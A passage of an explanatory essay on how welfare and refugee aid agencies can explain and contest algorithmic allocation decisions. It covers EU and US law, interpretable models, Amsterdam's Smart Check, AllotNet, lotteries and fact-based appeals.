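De Soye and colleagues held 12 focus groups with 150 Syrian and Lebanese participants. Both people who received aid and people who didn't described the selection as inconsistent, opaque and seemingly a matter of luck. This description was largely right for households close to the cut-off. The researchers concluded that the opacity of the test was the main source of misinformation, as a 2017 study of refugee targeting in Lebanon had also found. They had expected to write mainly about false rumours on social media.

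Without an official explanation, people came up with their own, including the belief that aid favours Syrians. Lebanon's disability allowance, which is open to all nationalities, caused no such resentment. The comparison is suggestive, but the allowance also differs in whom it serves and how it selects them. Development Pathways, the consultancy that published the article, also designed the allowance. Focus groups can show what people believe, but not how many believe it or whether a clearer formula would have changed their minds.

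A list of features could mislead refused families in Lebanon even if it were faithful. If a letter gave a sound roof as the main reason, the family would think they had been judged less needy than their neighbours, when the formula barely distinguishes the two households. A more accurate letter would read: "Your household is in severe need. We can pay only some such households, and our formula cannot reliably identify the worst off."

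### Secrecy and misreporting

Agencies often withhold their formulas because they fear people will adjust their answers to get aid. Jordan's fund raised a related concern, saying it limited declared expenses because many applicants had reported no income but high spending.

Some evidence supports this fear, though the clearest case involves officials rather than households. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), Camacho and Conover studied the poverty index that Colombia used to give benefits to households with scores below a cut-off. Once local officials received the formula, a suspicious number of scores appeared just below it. The excess was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive and smaller where newspaper circulation was higher. Keeping the formula from applicants would not have prevented this, because it was officials who misused it.

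*The (lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which the Indonesian government added questions about flat-screen televisions and mobile-phone SIM cards to its targeting census in randomly chosen provinces. Six months later, households in those provinces reported fewer televisions, but the difference later faded, and television sales did not change. People apparently hid some televisions from surveyors for a while without giving them up. They did not know the weights, but they could guess that a television would count against them, just as Jordanian applicants can guess that a car will.

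An agency also can't keep a weighted-sum formula secret for long if it sends applicants the exact SHAP contributions to their scores, because two neighbours who compare their lists can work out a weight. For example, if household size contributes +0.02 for a family of four and +0.08 for a family of six, each extra person adds 0.03.

The risk varies by feature. Takaful combines applicants' answers with data from 37 government agencies, so hiding a registered car is harder than understating income from casual work. An agency that can check an entry against a register loses little by telling a household how much the entry counted. For entries it can't check, the agency could tell the household which feature it used and what value it recorded, but not the weight. The household could still correct a mistake, which is the most important use of the explanation.

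### European data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the main judgment on what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile-phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to an Austrian woman, identified in the judgment as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. When she asked how it had reached her score, the agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand the score. But the agency disclosed nothing more, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling accepted that.

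CK went back to court, and the judges appointed an expert to determine what information the agency had to give her. The expert listed the personal data the agency had used, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the agency would also have to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Austrian judges had reason to want a check, because the information CK had received made her look very creditworthy, even though she had lost the contract because of the agency's assessment.

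The Court of Justice held that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). She must be able to understand which of her data the agency used and how. A complicated formula alone would not be enough, because she couldn't follow it. The Court suggested that telling her the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result could be sufficient.

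A SHAP list would probably fall short of this by itself, because it doesn't show how the result would change with different data. A shortened list also omits some of the data the agency used. A counterfactual is much closer to the Court's example, provided the agency runs the whole system, including the cut-off, to check whether the result would change. The words "actually applied" also rule out an explanation that is plausible but doesn't match the calculation.

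According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the judgment also covers explanations that an organisation believes would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. The organisation must give the material to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing rights. In an allocation case, a judge could therefore check other families' predictions without showing them to the applicant.

This right has a large gap because it covers only decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Togo's phone-based selection would have qualified if a European authority had run it, but decisions by Dutch officers who choose among GeoMatch's suggestions might not. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice narrowed the gap by treating a score as an automated decision in itself if the recipient draws strongly on it.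 An office whose staff nearly always accept the recommendation therefore can't avoid the duty just by having them sign each decision.

Welfare offices also tend to rely on a law that authorises the automated decision, rather than on a contract or the applicant's consent. The GDPR then leaves the safeguards to that law, which may or may not include a right to human review. An applicant could get a good explanation and still have to look in national law for a way to contest the decision.

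### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also covers decisions in which a person has the final say. It applies when an organisation uses the output of a listed high-risk system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Anyone subject to such a decision who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the "main elements of the decision taken".

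The list includes systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits, so it would cover many welfare rankings. Refugee placement fits less clearly, because the entries on migration include the examination of asylum applications but not the choice of where accepted refugees will live.

It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, but not Article 86. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that provisions neither postponed nor already in force began to apply on 2 August 2026.

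| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| Article 86, the right to an explanation | 2 August 2026 |
| the rules that classify listed systems as high-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| deadline for systems that public authorities already use | 2 August 2030 |

Article 86 therefore already applies, but the rule that makes a listed system "high-risk" does not yet. A welfare office could argue that no listed system is legally high-risk before December 2027, so nobody has a right to an explanation until then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list, and that the EU could have postponed it along with the other rules but didn't. The wording favours the office, but the amended Act doesn't settle the question. If the office's system was in use before December 2027 and its design hasn't changed significantly since, the office could also claim that it has until August 2030 to comply.

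A feature attribution would meet only part of this duty. To explain the system's role, an office would have to describe what the model predicted, how the recommendation followed from it and whether the caseworker could depart from it. The main elements of an allocation decision may also include the budget, the cut-off and other people's claims, which a feature attribution for the prediction about the applicant leaves out.

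### Credit refusals in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give applicants the principal reasons for refusing them credit. Shanklin and colleagues explain that the official interpretation of Regulation B, which contains the rules, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. But it does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it may choose its own method of selecting reasons.

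This duty remains after two recent changes. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees these rules, stated that they apply in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, along with other guidance, but the law and the official interpretation stayed the same. In April 2026, the bureau removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a practice that harmed a protected group, even if the harm was unintended. The new rule kept the notices and the ban on intentional discrimination. An applicant can therefore still learn from a notice that a lender used a feature that disadvantages one group, but has fewer ways to act on it.

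Feature attribution fits this duty better than it fits the European ones, because the notice is a short list without numbers, which SHAP can produce. The list could still break the accuracy rule, because two features that share a large joint effect may each rank too low to appear on it. A lender would have to defend its claim that the listed features were the principal reasons. These rules apply only to credit, so they don't require an American housing office to explain its waiting list.

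### Idaho's care budgets

Idaho's Medicaid programme, part of the American public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities, gives adults with developmental disabilities individual care budgets according to need. The state calculated these budgets with a statistical formula. When it cut many of them, the state did not adequately explain why in its letters, and it called the formula a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued the state in 2012, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

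In 2015, a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the state from cutting budgets without proper notice of the reasons. In 2016, the trial court ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of care, violating their constitutional right to due process. According to the ACLU, the formula's developers had thrown out about two-thirds of their historical records as unusable before fitting it.

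A local attribution could have partly met the duty to give notice. Someone whose budget had fallen could have learned which of her assessment answers lowered it, and the state could have separated the effect of her answers from that of the new formula, as in Mariam's case. But the attribution would not have made the formula lawful, because explaining an arbitrary calculation exactly doesn't make it less arbitrary. It also would not have revealed the discarded records, which the plaintiffs found only after the state had to disclose how the formula worked.

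Idaho's participants were in a strong position because the law already entitled them to care. Due process protects people against losing something they have a legal claim to. Applicants for a scarce good that the law promises to nobody, such as a subsidised flat, may have no comparable right to reasons.

### UN agencies and the SAFE AI framework

Refugees who are refused aid by a UN agency have even fewer legal options. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations protects the UN from every form of legal process unless it waives its immunity. UNHCR and the World Food Programme are part of the UN, so a family refused aid in Lebanon can't ask a Lebanese or European court to order an explanation. The convention does require the UN to provide ways of settling private-law disputes, but a refusal of aid would be hard to classify as one. UNHCR's data-protection policy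 lets refugees request their personal data and have mistakes corrected, but the agency itself decides what the policy requires.

Charities generally don't have this immunity. The GDPR covers organisations established in the EU even when they handle data about people elsewhere. A German charity that let a model alone choose whom to pay in Lebanon could therefore owe a refused applicant an explanation under the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling. An applicant there whom UNHCR refused using the same model would have no right to one.

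*SAFE AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) offers humanitarian bodies a common standard. The British government funded the framework, and the Alan Turing Institute developed it with CDAC Network, an alliance for trustworthy information in crises, and the consultancy Humanitarian AI Advisory. It recognises people's rights to know when automation is in use, to understand how it shapes decisions about them, and to contest those decisions. Its intended users include the large UN agencies, but it is not binding.

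The framework divides uses of AI into three tiers. The middle tier covers systems that influence targeting while staff keep oversight. The highest tier covers systems that directly affect people's access to assistance, and it requires organisations to involve affected communities in the design. An organisation that is unsure which tier applies should choose the higher one. McElhinney and colleagues also ask agencies to secure the right to audit a supplier's system and to separate the team that builds a system from the people who approve it.

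The main record is a Transparency Card, which sets out the system's purpose, data, tests, oversight and routes for complaint. If an agency can't give affected people a clear and accessible way to challenge errors, it should pause, redesign or stop the system. By that standard, an agency would struggle to justify a message that gives no reason and no way to appeal.

A Transparency Card describes the system as a whole, so a refused family would still need an explanation of its own case. A faithful local attribution could help fulfil the right to understand, especially if it listed the entries the agency had recorded. To contest the decision, the family would also need the cut-off, a deadline and someone with the power to change the result.

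Agencies currently apply the framework to themselves. McElhinney and colleagues plan an independent audit function for a second phase, but it still needs funding. Until it exists, a donor that makes the framework a condition of its grants probably has more power than any court to get refused families an explanation.

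## What can replace or supplement a post-hoc explanation?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining complex ones afterwards.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin's main objection to post-hoc explanations is that they must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation matched the model in every case, an agency could use the explanation instead of the model. If it matches in 90% of cases, a tenth of the explanations are wrong and nobody knows which. An explanation can also reproduce a model's outputs using different features. COMPAS, the commercial tool behind the dataset of American defendants, predicts whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, with race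 as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong holds for an explanation of a whole model, but not for every explanation of a single case. For example, "With a sound roof, this household would have scored 0.3" is exactly true of the invented aid model and much shorter than a description of its hundred trees. Her argument is stronger against methods such as LIME, which replace the model with a simpler one.

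Two of her objections are practical. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so a judge has to add it to the score by hand, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries per person. If staff mistype 1% of entries independently of each other, the share of files with at least one mistake is

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 73\%.$$

With the 12 traits in Togo's proxy means test, the share would be 11%. Short models do better in this comparison whether or not anyone reads them, though many typing errors are too small to change a decision.

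### The cost in accuracy

Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, at least for tabular data with meaningful features, though many developers assume they must be. When she helped predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team gained more from reading its models than from choosing among algorithms, because reading them helped it find and correct mistakes in the data.

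The evidence from other tasks is mixed.

| Task and measure | Interpretable model | Complex model |
|---|---|---|
| predicting rearrest in the United States | three if-then rules on age and past crimes | COMPAS, equally accurate |
| German Credit, accuracy | 74% (logistic regression) | 75% (boosted trees), 76% (neural network) |
| phone data in Togo, share of the poorest missed | 68% (rule based on phone spending) | 53% (boosted trees) |
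| surveys in nine African countries, progress towards the result with perfect information | 14.6% (linear formula) | 20.7% (flexible predictor) |

The German Credit figures come from Sun and colleagues, including Rudin. Accuracy varied by two to three percentage points depending on how the data were split, so the differences between the models mean little. COMPAS is a weak benchmark, since a simple model can match a poor complex one. But Rudin also cites research in which standard machine-learning methods predicted rearrest about as well as interpretable ones.

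The losses on poverty data are larger. In Togo, the interpretable rule missed 68 of every 100 people in the target group, 15 more than the complex model. Appeals and corrections would have to recover 22% of those 68 people to make up the difference. However, the rule used only one feature, so a better interpretable model might have lost less. Phone records also don't meet Rudin's condition, because developers have to turn them into hundreds of statistics that mean little to a caseworker. Household surveys do meet it, but Carrillo and colleagues still kept a complex model because their interpretable ones were substantially less accurate.

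The African figures come from Yamin's 2026 simulations, which also show another way to recover accuracy. The linear formula performed better with an allocation rule that allowed for prediction errors than the flexible predictor did with the usual rule. An agency should therefore try improving its allocation rule before giving up a formula that people can read.

Using fewer inputs can also make a model easier to follow. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues predicted long-term unemployment from five groups of features in German employment records, and tested the predictions on 86,692 cases. People's past dealings with the employment agency, such as earlier unemployment and benefits, provided nearly all the useful information. This shows that few inputs are enough. The team suggests that a simple rule based on this history may also be enough, but they used boosted trees throughout, so their results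 don't establish that.

How much a loss of accuracy matters also depends on the programme's goal. In the same team's simulation of cash transfers in Ethiopia, better information about households was worth relatively little when the goal was to reach as many people below the poverty line as possible, but much more when the goal gave extra weight to the very poorest. The team varied the number of households surveyed and kept the type of model the same, but a less accurate model would probably matter in a similar way.

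### Points, rules and curves

A scoring system gives each answer a small whole number of points and compares the total with a cut-off. To build one, a developer limits the number of questions, then either fits their weights to past cases and rounds them or has a program search for the best whole-number weights. The invented aid model fits on a card. It gives a household one point for many dependants, one for a poor roof and four more for both, and grants aid to any household with more than two points. A caseworker can see from the card that a household with both hardships has six points and would drop to one if it repaired its roof.

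A rule list is shorter still. For the same model it would read, "If the household has many dependants and a poor roof, give aid; otherwise, do not." The list gives the same decisions but no longer ranks the households that miss out, so it can't show whom to add if the budget grows. Reducing a long questionnaire to three rules would leave large groups tied.

Additive models allow more detail. They give each feature its own curve and add up the heights of the curves. The Explainable Boosting Machine, a common version, also allows for some pairs of features:

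$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j)} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability, $\beta_0$ is a constant, $f_i$ is the curve for feature $i$, and $f_{ij}$ is a table for the pair of features $i$ and $j$.

1. The program starts with the constant and fits a very small tree to the remaining errors, using only the first feature.
2. It adds a small fraction of that tree to the prediction, then does the same with the second feature, and so on through the list.
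3. It repeats the cycle many times and adds up all the trees for each feature, which gives that feature's curve.
4. It looks for pairs of features that explain the remaining errors and fits a table for each of the most useful ones.

A curve shows how a newborn would change a family's score, which a SHAP value does not. If the curve for household size is at 0.20 for five members and 0.35 for six, a newborn adds 0.15 to the log-odds for every family of five, unless the model also pairs household size with another feature. A caseworker can also check the tables for a few such pairs, but a model with dozens of them is hardly easier to follow than boosted trees.

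### Short, exact reasons from complex models

Sun and colleagues keep the complex model but train it so that fewer features are enough to explain each decision. To count them, a program resets each feature in turn to its reference value, then every pair, and so on until the result changes, so the first answer it finds is exact and uses the fewest possible features. On the German Credit dataset, the average count was below two for every type of model they tried. The search gets slower when decisions depend on more features. The smallest Novissi model has about 105 million possible sets of three features.

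To make the reasons shorter, they add a penalty during training:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\Bigl(\min_j\, g\bigl(x_i^{(j)}\bigr),\; t\Bigr),$$

where $n$ is the number of cases that score above the cut-off $t$, $g$ is the score, and $x_i^{(j)}$ is case $i$ with feature $j$ reset. Consider again the household that scored 0.65 against a cut-off of 0.53. The most effective single reset lowered its score to 0.56, so its term in the penalty is 0.56. Training pushes this down until one reset is enough to reach the cut-off, after which the penalty stops rewarding further change. On Adult, the income dataset, the method brought the count down to one for every case with little loss of accuracy. Training a neural network this way took about two to three times as long as usual.

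The drawbacks were greater when Sun and colleagues excluded age and sex from the reasons given for the predictions of a linear model trained on the COMPAS data. Before retraining, changing the remaining features could not reverse 34% of the high-risk predictions. Retraining reduced this share to 3%, but accuracy fell from 68% to 65%. Sun and colleagues also warn that such restrictions can hide bias.

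Critics of the counterfactual method DiCE say it produces nonsense. For one defendant, it found that raising the number of juvenile crimes from one to five would change the prediction to "will not reoffend". This is terrible advice, but it accurately describes the model, and an auditor would want to know that more crimes can lower someone's predicted risk. The shorter explanation, that the prediction would change if the defendant had one prior crime instead of two, is more sensible but hides that defect.

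### Readable allocation rules

An interpretable prediction doesn't account for the budget or other people's claims, so some researchers make the allocation rule itself short enough to read. *Interpretable Optimal Stopping* (2018) describes how Azizi and co-authors did this for homeless young people on a waiting list for housing. Their program searches for the best priority rule of a permitted form, such as a weighted sum of answers, a decision tree or a combination of the two. The paper also describes an earlier project in which Bertsimas and co-authors worked out fair matches between patients and donors, then fitted a simple scoring formula to them.

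*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) describes decision trees that assign housing directly from answers to the VI-SPDAT, the vulnerability questionnaire that St. Louis also used. Each question divides people into two groups. Everyone who reaches the same end point has the same chance of each kind of help, and the expected number of places assigned can't exceed the supply. The policy recommended at the time did not meet this limit because it assigned more housing than existed. The paper measures how readable a tree is by counting its questions and the features they use.

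Suppose there are 100 young people, 20 places in permanent housing with support, and 30 short-term rent subsidies. A decision tree first splits the group by chronic illness. The 25 people who have one each get an 80% chance of permanent housing, which uses all 20 places. The tree then splits the other 75 by whether they slept outside last month, and the 30 who did get a subsidy. Someone without a chronic illness who slept indoors can see from the tree exactly why she got neither.

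A short tree has to group together people who differ. Two young people with chronic illnesses get the same 80% chance even if one is much sicker. Adding a question would separate them but make the rule harder to read, so the agency has to decide how much detail is worth including.

### AllotNet

AllotNet, which Nowak published in November 2026, is an attempt to build an interpretable system for allocating humanitarian aid. It is meant to learn how people from many cultures think scarce aid should be shared. Participants in an online study called Allot face 27 dilemmas in which the budget never covers everyone, and the model learns from their choices. For option $a$ it computes

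$$u_a = \sum_{k=1}^{8} g_k\,(x_a \cdot B_k) + 0.3\,r_a.$$

The 15 numbers in $x_a$ describe the option, seven of them by ethical criteria. Each $B_k$ is a list of 15 weights representing one moral outlook, and $g_k$ is how closely the participant fits that outlook. The term $r_a$ is a small correction from a neural network. The higher an option's $u_a$, the more likely the participant is to choose it. The eight lists contain only 120 numbers, so anyone who has them can read them.

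Three more parts turn these judgements into an aid plan. Written formulas convert a household's survey answers into the seven criteria. A second neural network predicts how the household would respond to each of up to 81 combinations of cash, vouchers or food. A planner then allocates the budget to the combinations that reduce the most need per dollar. For operational decisions, the system leaves out the weights for group membership and for similarity to the participant.

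The result is a queue for human review. Staff can veto entries and change the weights, and the system "may not reject anyone on its own". But unless a person looks beyond the plan, the households it leaves out get nothing, as they would if the system had rejected them. In a demonstration with 400,000 invented households, 272,508 needed money and the plan covered 109,650, leaving out 162,858.

Nowak tested AllotNet on about 104 million answers from an invented population whose moral views he had fixed in advance. The model passed all 16 checks, ranked the seven criteria in the correct order and largely recovered the hidden moral groups. The planner achieved 99.4% of the benefit that the same search achieved with perfect knowledge of the invented outcomes. But the test suited the model unusually well, because the invented people followed eight sets of simple weights and AllotNet has eight lists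 to fit to them. Nowak acknowledges this, and also that two checks were weaker than their titles suggest.

"Nothing has been trained on real data yet," he writes. The only real answers came from 12 people who tried the study before its launch, and he excluded them. He also expects the finished study to be too small for the neural correction and plans to compare AllotNet with a standard statistical model.

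An interpretable measure of need doesn't explain who gets aid. In the demonstration, only 384 of the 1,000 households with the highest need scores were in the plan.

| Household | Rank by need | Share of basic costs it can't cover | Monthly basic costs | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 82% | $78.50 | $32.10 a month |
| B | 281 | 97% | $271.97 | none |
| C | 221,544 | 6% | $106.13 | $5.90 a month |

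Household B is worse off than A but costs more to help. The planner prefers C because a small payment closes its whole gap. Larger families generally lose out, because the measure of benefit doesn't count how many people a payment helps. A caseworker who saw only B's need score would expect B to be near the front of the queue. The choice also depends on the second neural network, which has 12,677 parameters and is not interpretable. Outsiders can't yet see even the 120 numbers, because Nowak is withholding the names and weights of the criteria until August 2030 to avoid influencing participants.

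### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam's Smart Check shows that an interpretable model can fail in ordinary use. The city wanted to use it to decide which welfare applications needed a closer look. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group, obtained its code and documents and had the city run further tests. The model was an Explainable Boosting Machine with 15 features, and the city sent any application that scored above 0.56 to an investigator. According to the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the tool would show which data had led to a flag.

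The city first tested the model on past applications, where a flag had no consequences. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of those with it. Developers then reweighted the training cases. Among cases that had merited investigation, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and they did the opposite among the rest. This removed most of the difference on the past applications.

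In a live pilot in mid-2023, the bias reversed. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The city had hoped for fewer investigations that found more problems, but it got more investigations that were hardly more likely to find anything than before. It shelved the system in November 2023. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) says that biases "remained" in the pilot, but the main ones had reversed.

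One cause was the training data. More than half of the training cases carried the label "investigation worthy", while staff had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Suppose that 7% of new applications really deserved investigation, that half of the training cases did, and that nothing else differed. The odds for someone exactly at the cut-off would then be

$$\frac{0.56}{0.44} \times \frac{0.07}{0.93} \approx 0.096,$$

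which is a chance of about 9% instead of 56%. In an additive model, this error is entirely in the constant. All 15 curves could be right and the model would still flag far too many people, so studying the curves would not reveal the problem. Lighthouse Reports notes that a higher cut-off could have fixed it.

The labels were a deeper problem because they recorded what earlier caseworkers had considered suspicious, which the city admitted was partly subjective. A model can be fully interpretable and still reproduce such judgements. Nationality and sex were also not among the features, so no curve could show how the errors would be distributed across those groups. The city found out by checking outcomes, which it could have done with any model. Lighthouse Reports could not fully explain why the bias reversed.

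### Rerunning the allocation

Staff can also learn how a fact affects a decision by changing that fact and running the system again. They need to rerun the whole allocation, because a new score alone doesn't show whether the result would change. In the earlier example of 100 households and 30 grants, the household in 30th place scores 0.66 and the one in 37th place scores 0.62. A caseworker finds that the 37th household's file omits a child, and the corrected record scores 0.69. The rerun moves that household above the cut-off and the 30th household below it. The screen should show both changes, so that the caseworker knows another household would lose its place because of the correction.

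Rerunning the allocation is practical even for large programmes. The faster versions of AllotNet's software planned aid for 100,000 households in 30 to 38 seconds on a single processor thread. A rerun also avoids the choice of reference that complicates SHAP, because the caseworker specifies the comparison.

Staff might try different entries until a favoured family qualifies. An agency can let them test entries freely, but it can also record every run and require evidence before they save a change.

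### Publishing the rule and the cut-off

If the rule is short, the agency can publish it and let applicants work out their own scores. Someone with a points card can spot that their record omits a child or describes their roof wrongly, without needing a model explained. The agency can publish the points before people apply, but it usually can't announce the cut-off until it has ranked everyone.

Publishing a points-based scoring system gives applicants more reason to answer falsely, so more of the points should come from facts the agency can check. Publishing a model made of a hundred decision trees would be far less useful to applicants, although researchers could test it.

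### Lotteries among near-equal cases

When a model can't reliably distinguish between two households, ranking them gives a false impression of precision. Jain, Creel and Wilson argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) that agencies should often draw lots instead. They borrow the philosopher John Broome's idea that a lottery respects people's claims to a good because everyone with a claim gets a chance, including those who end up with nothing. They add that if several organisations always choose the same people, none of them learns how the people they didn't choose would have done.

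Choosing by lot can reduce accuracy very little. In the earlier calculation for Lebanon, the formula picked the poorer of two households 57% of the time when their monthly spending differed by $5 a person. In such pairs, a household chosen by lot would spend, on average, $0.35 more per person a month than the one the formula chose.

An agency could draw lots among applicants whose scores are too close to the cut-off to separate. Suppose it has 30 grants, and 22 applicants score clearly above this group of 20. It pays the 22, then draws eight names from the group, so each member has a 40% chance. It can give the other 12 a complete and true explanation of why they missed out: "Our scores could not separate you from the people who received the last grants, so we drew lots."

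Someone who scores just below the range still gets no chance. A weighted lottery avoids this by letting the chance rise gradually with the score, though it is harder to explain. If the model is very inaccurate, the range may include most applicants. Refugees in Lebanon already described the selection there as a matter of luck. With a public draw, they would at least know their chances and could see that nobody had arranged the result.

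### Appeals about the facts

Most refused applicants can check basic facts about their household, such as the number of children, though few can dispute a model's trees or weights. An appeal can therefore start with the household's record, without anyone having to decide which explanation method is right. The agency shows the applicant every entry it used, she corrects any errors, and a staff member checks the evidence and reruns the allocation. If the corrected result is above the original cut-off, she gets the aid.

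Agencies need to set money aside for such appeals, or each successful one will take a grant from someone else. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 households based on 12 entries each, and 1% of the entries are wrong. About 114 files will contain a mistake. If one in ten of those households was refused because of the mistake, the agency needs about 11 grants in reserve. People will rarely appeal mistakes that helped them get aid, so the agency has to look for those in its own checks.

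Correct entries can still lead to a bad decision. The model may ignore a fact that matters, as COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the crime, so the reviewer also needs the power to consider evidence the model never used. Checking the entries would not have fixed Smart Check's labels either. But if an agency records why appeals succeed, it may notice that many of them come from one district or one kind of household, and can then examine the model for a fault that no single applicant could have proved.
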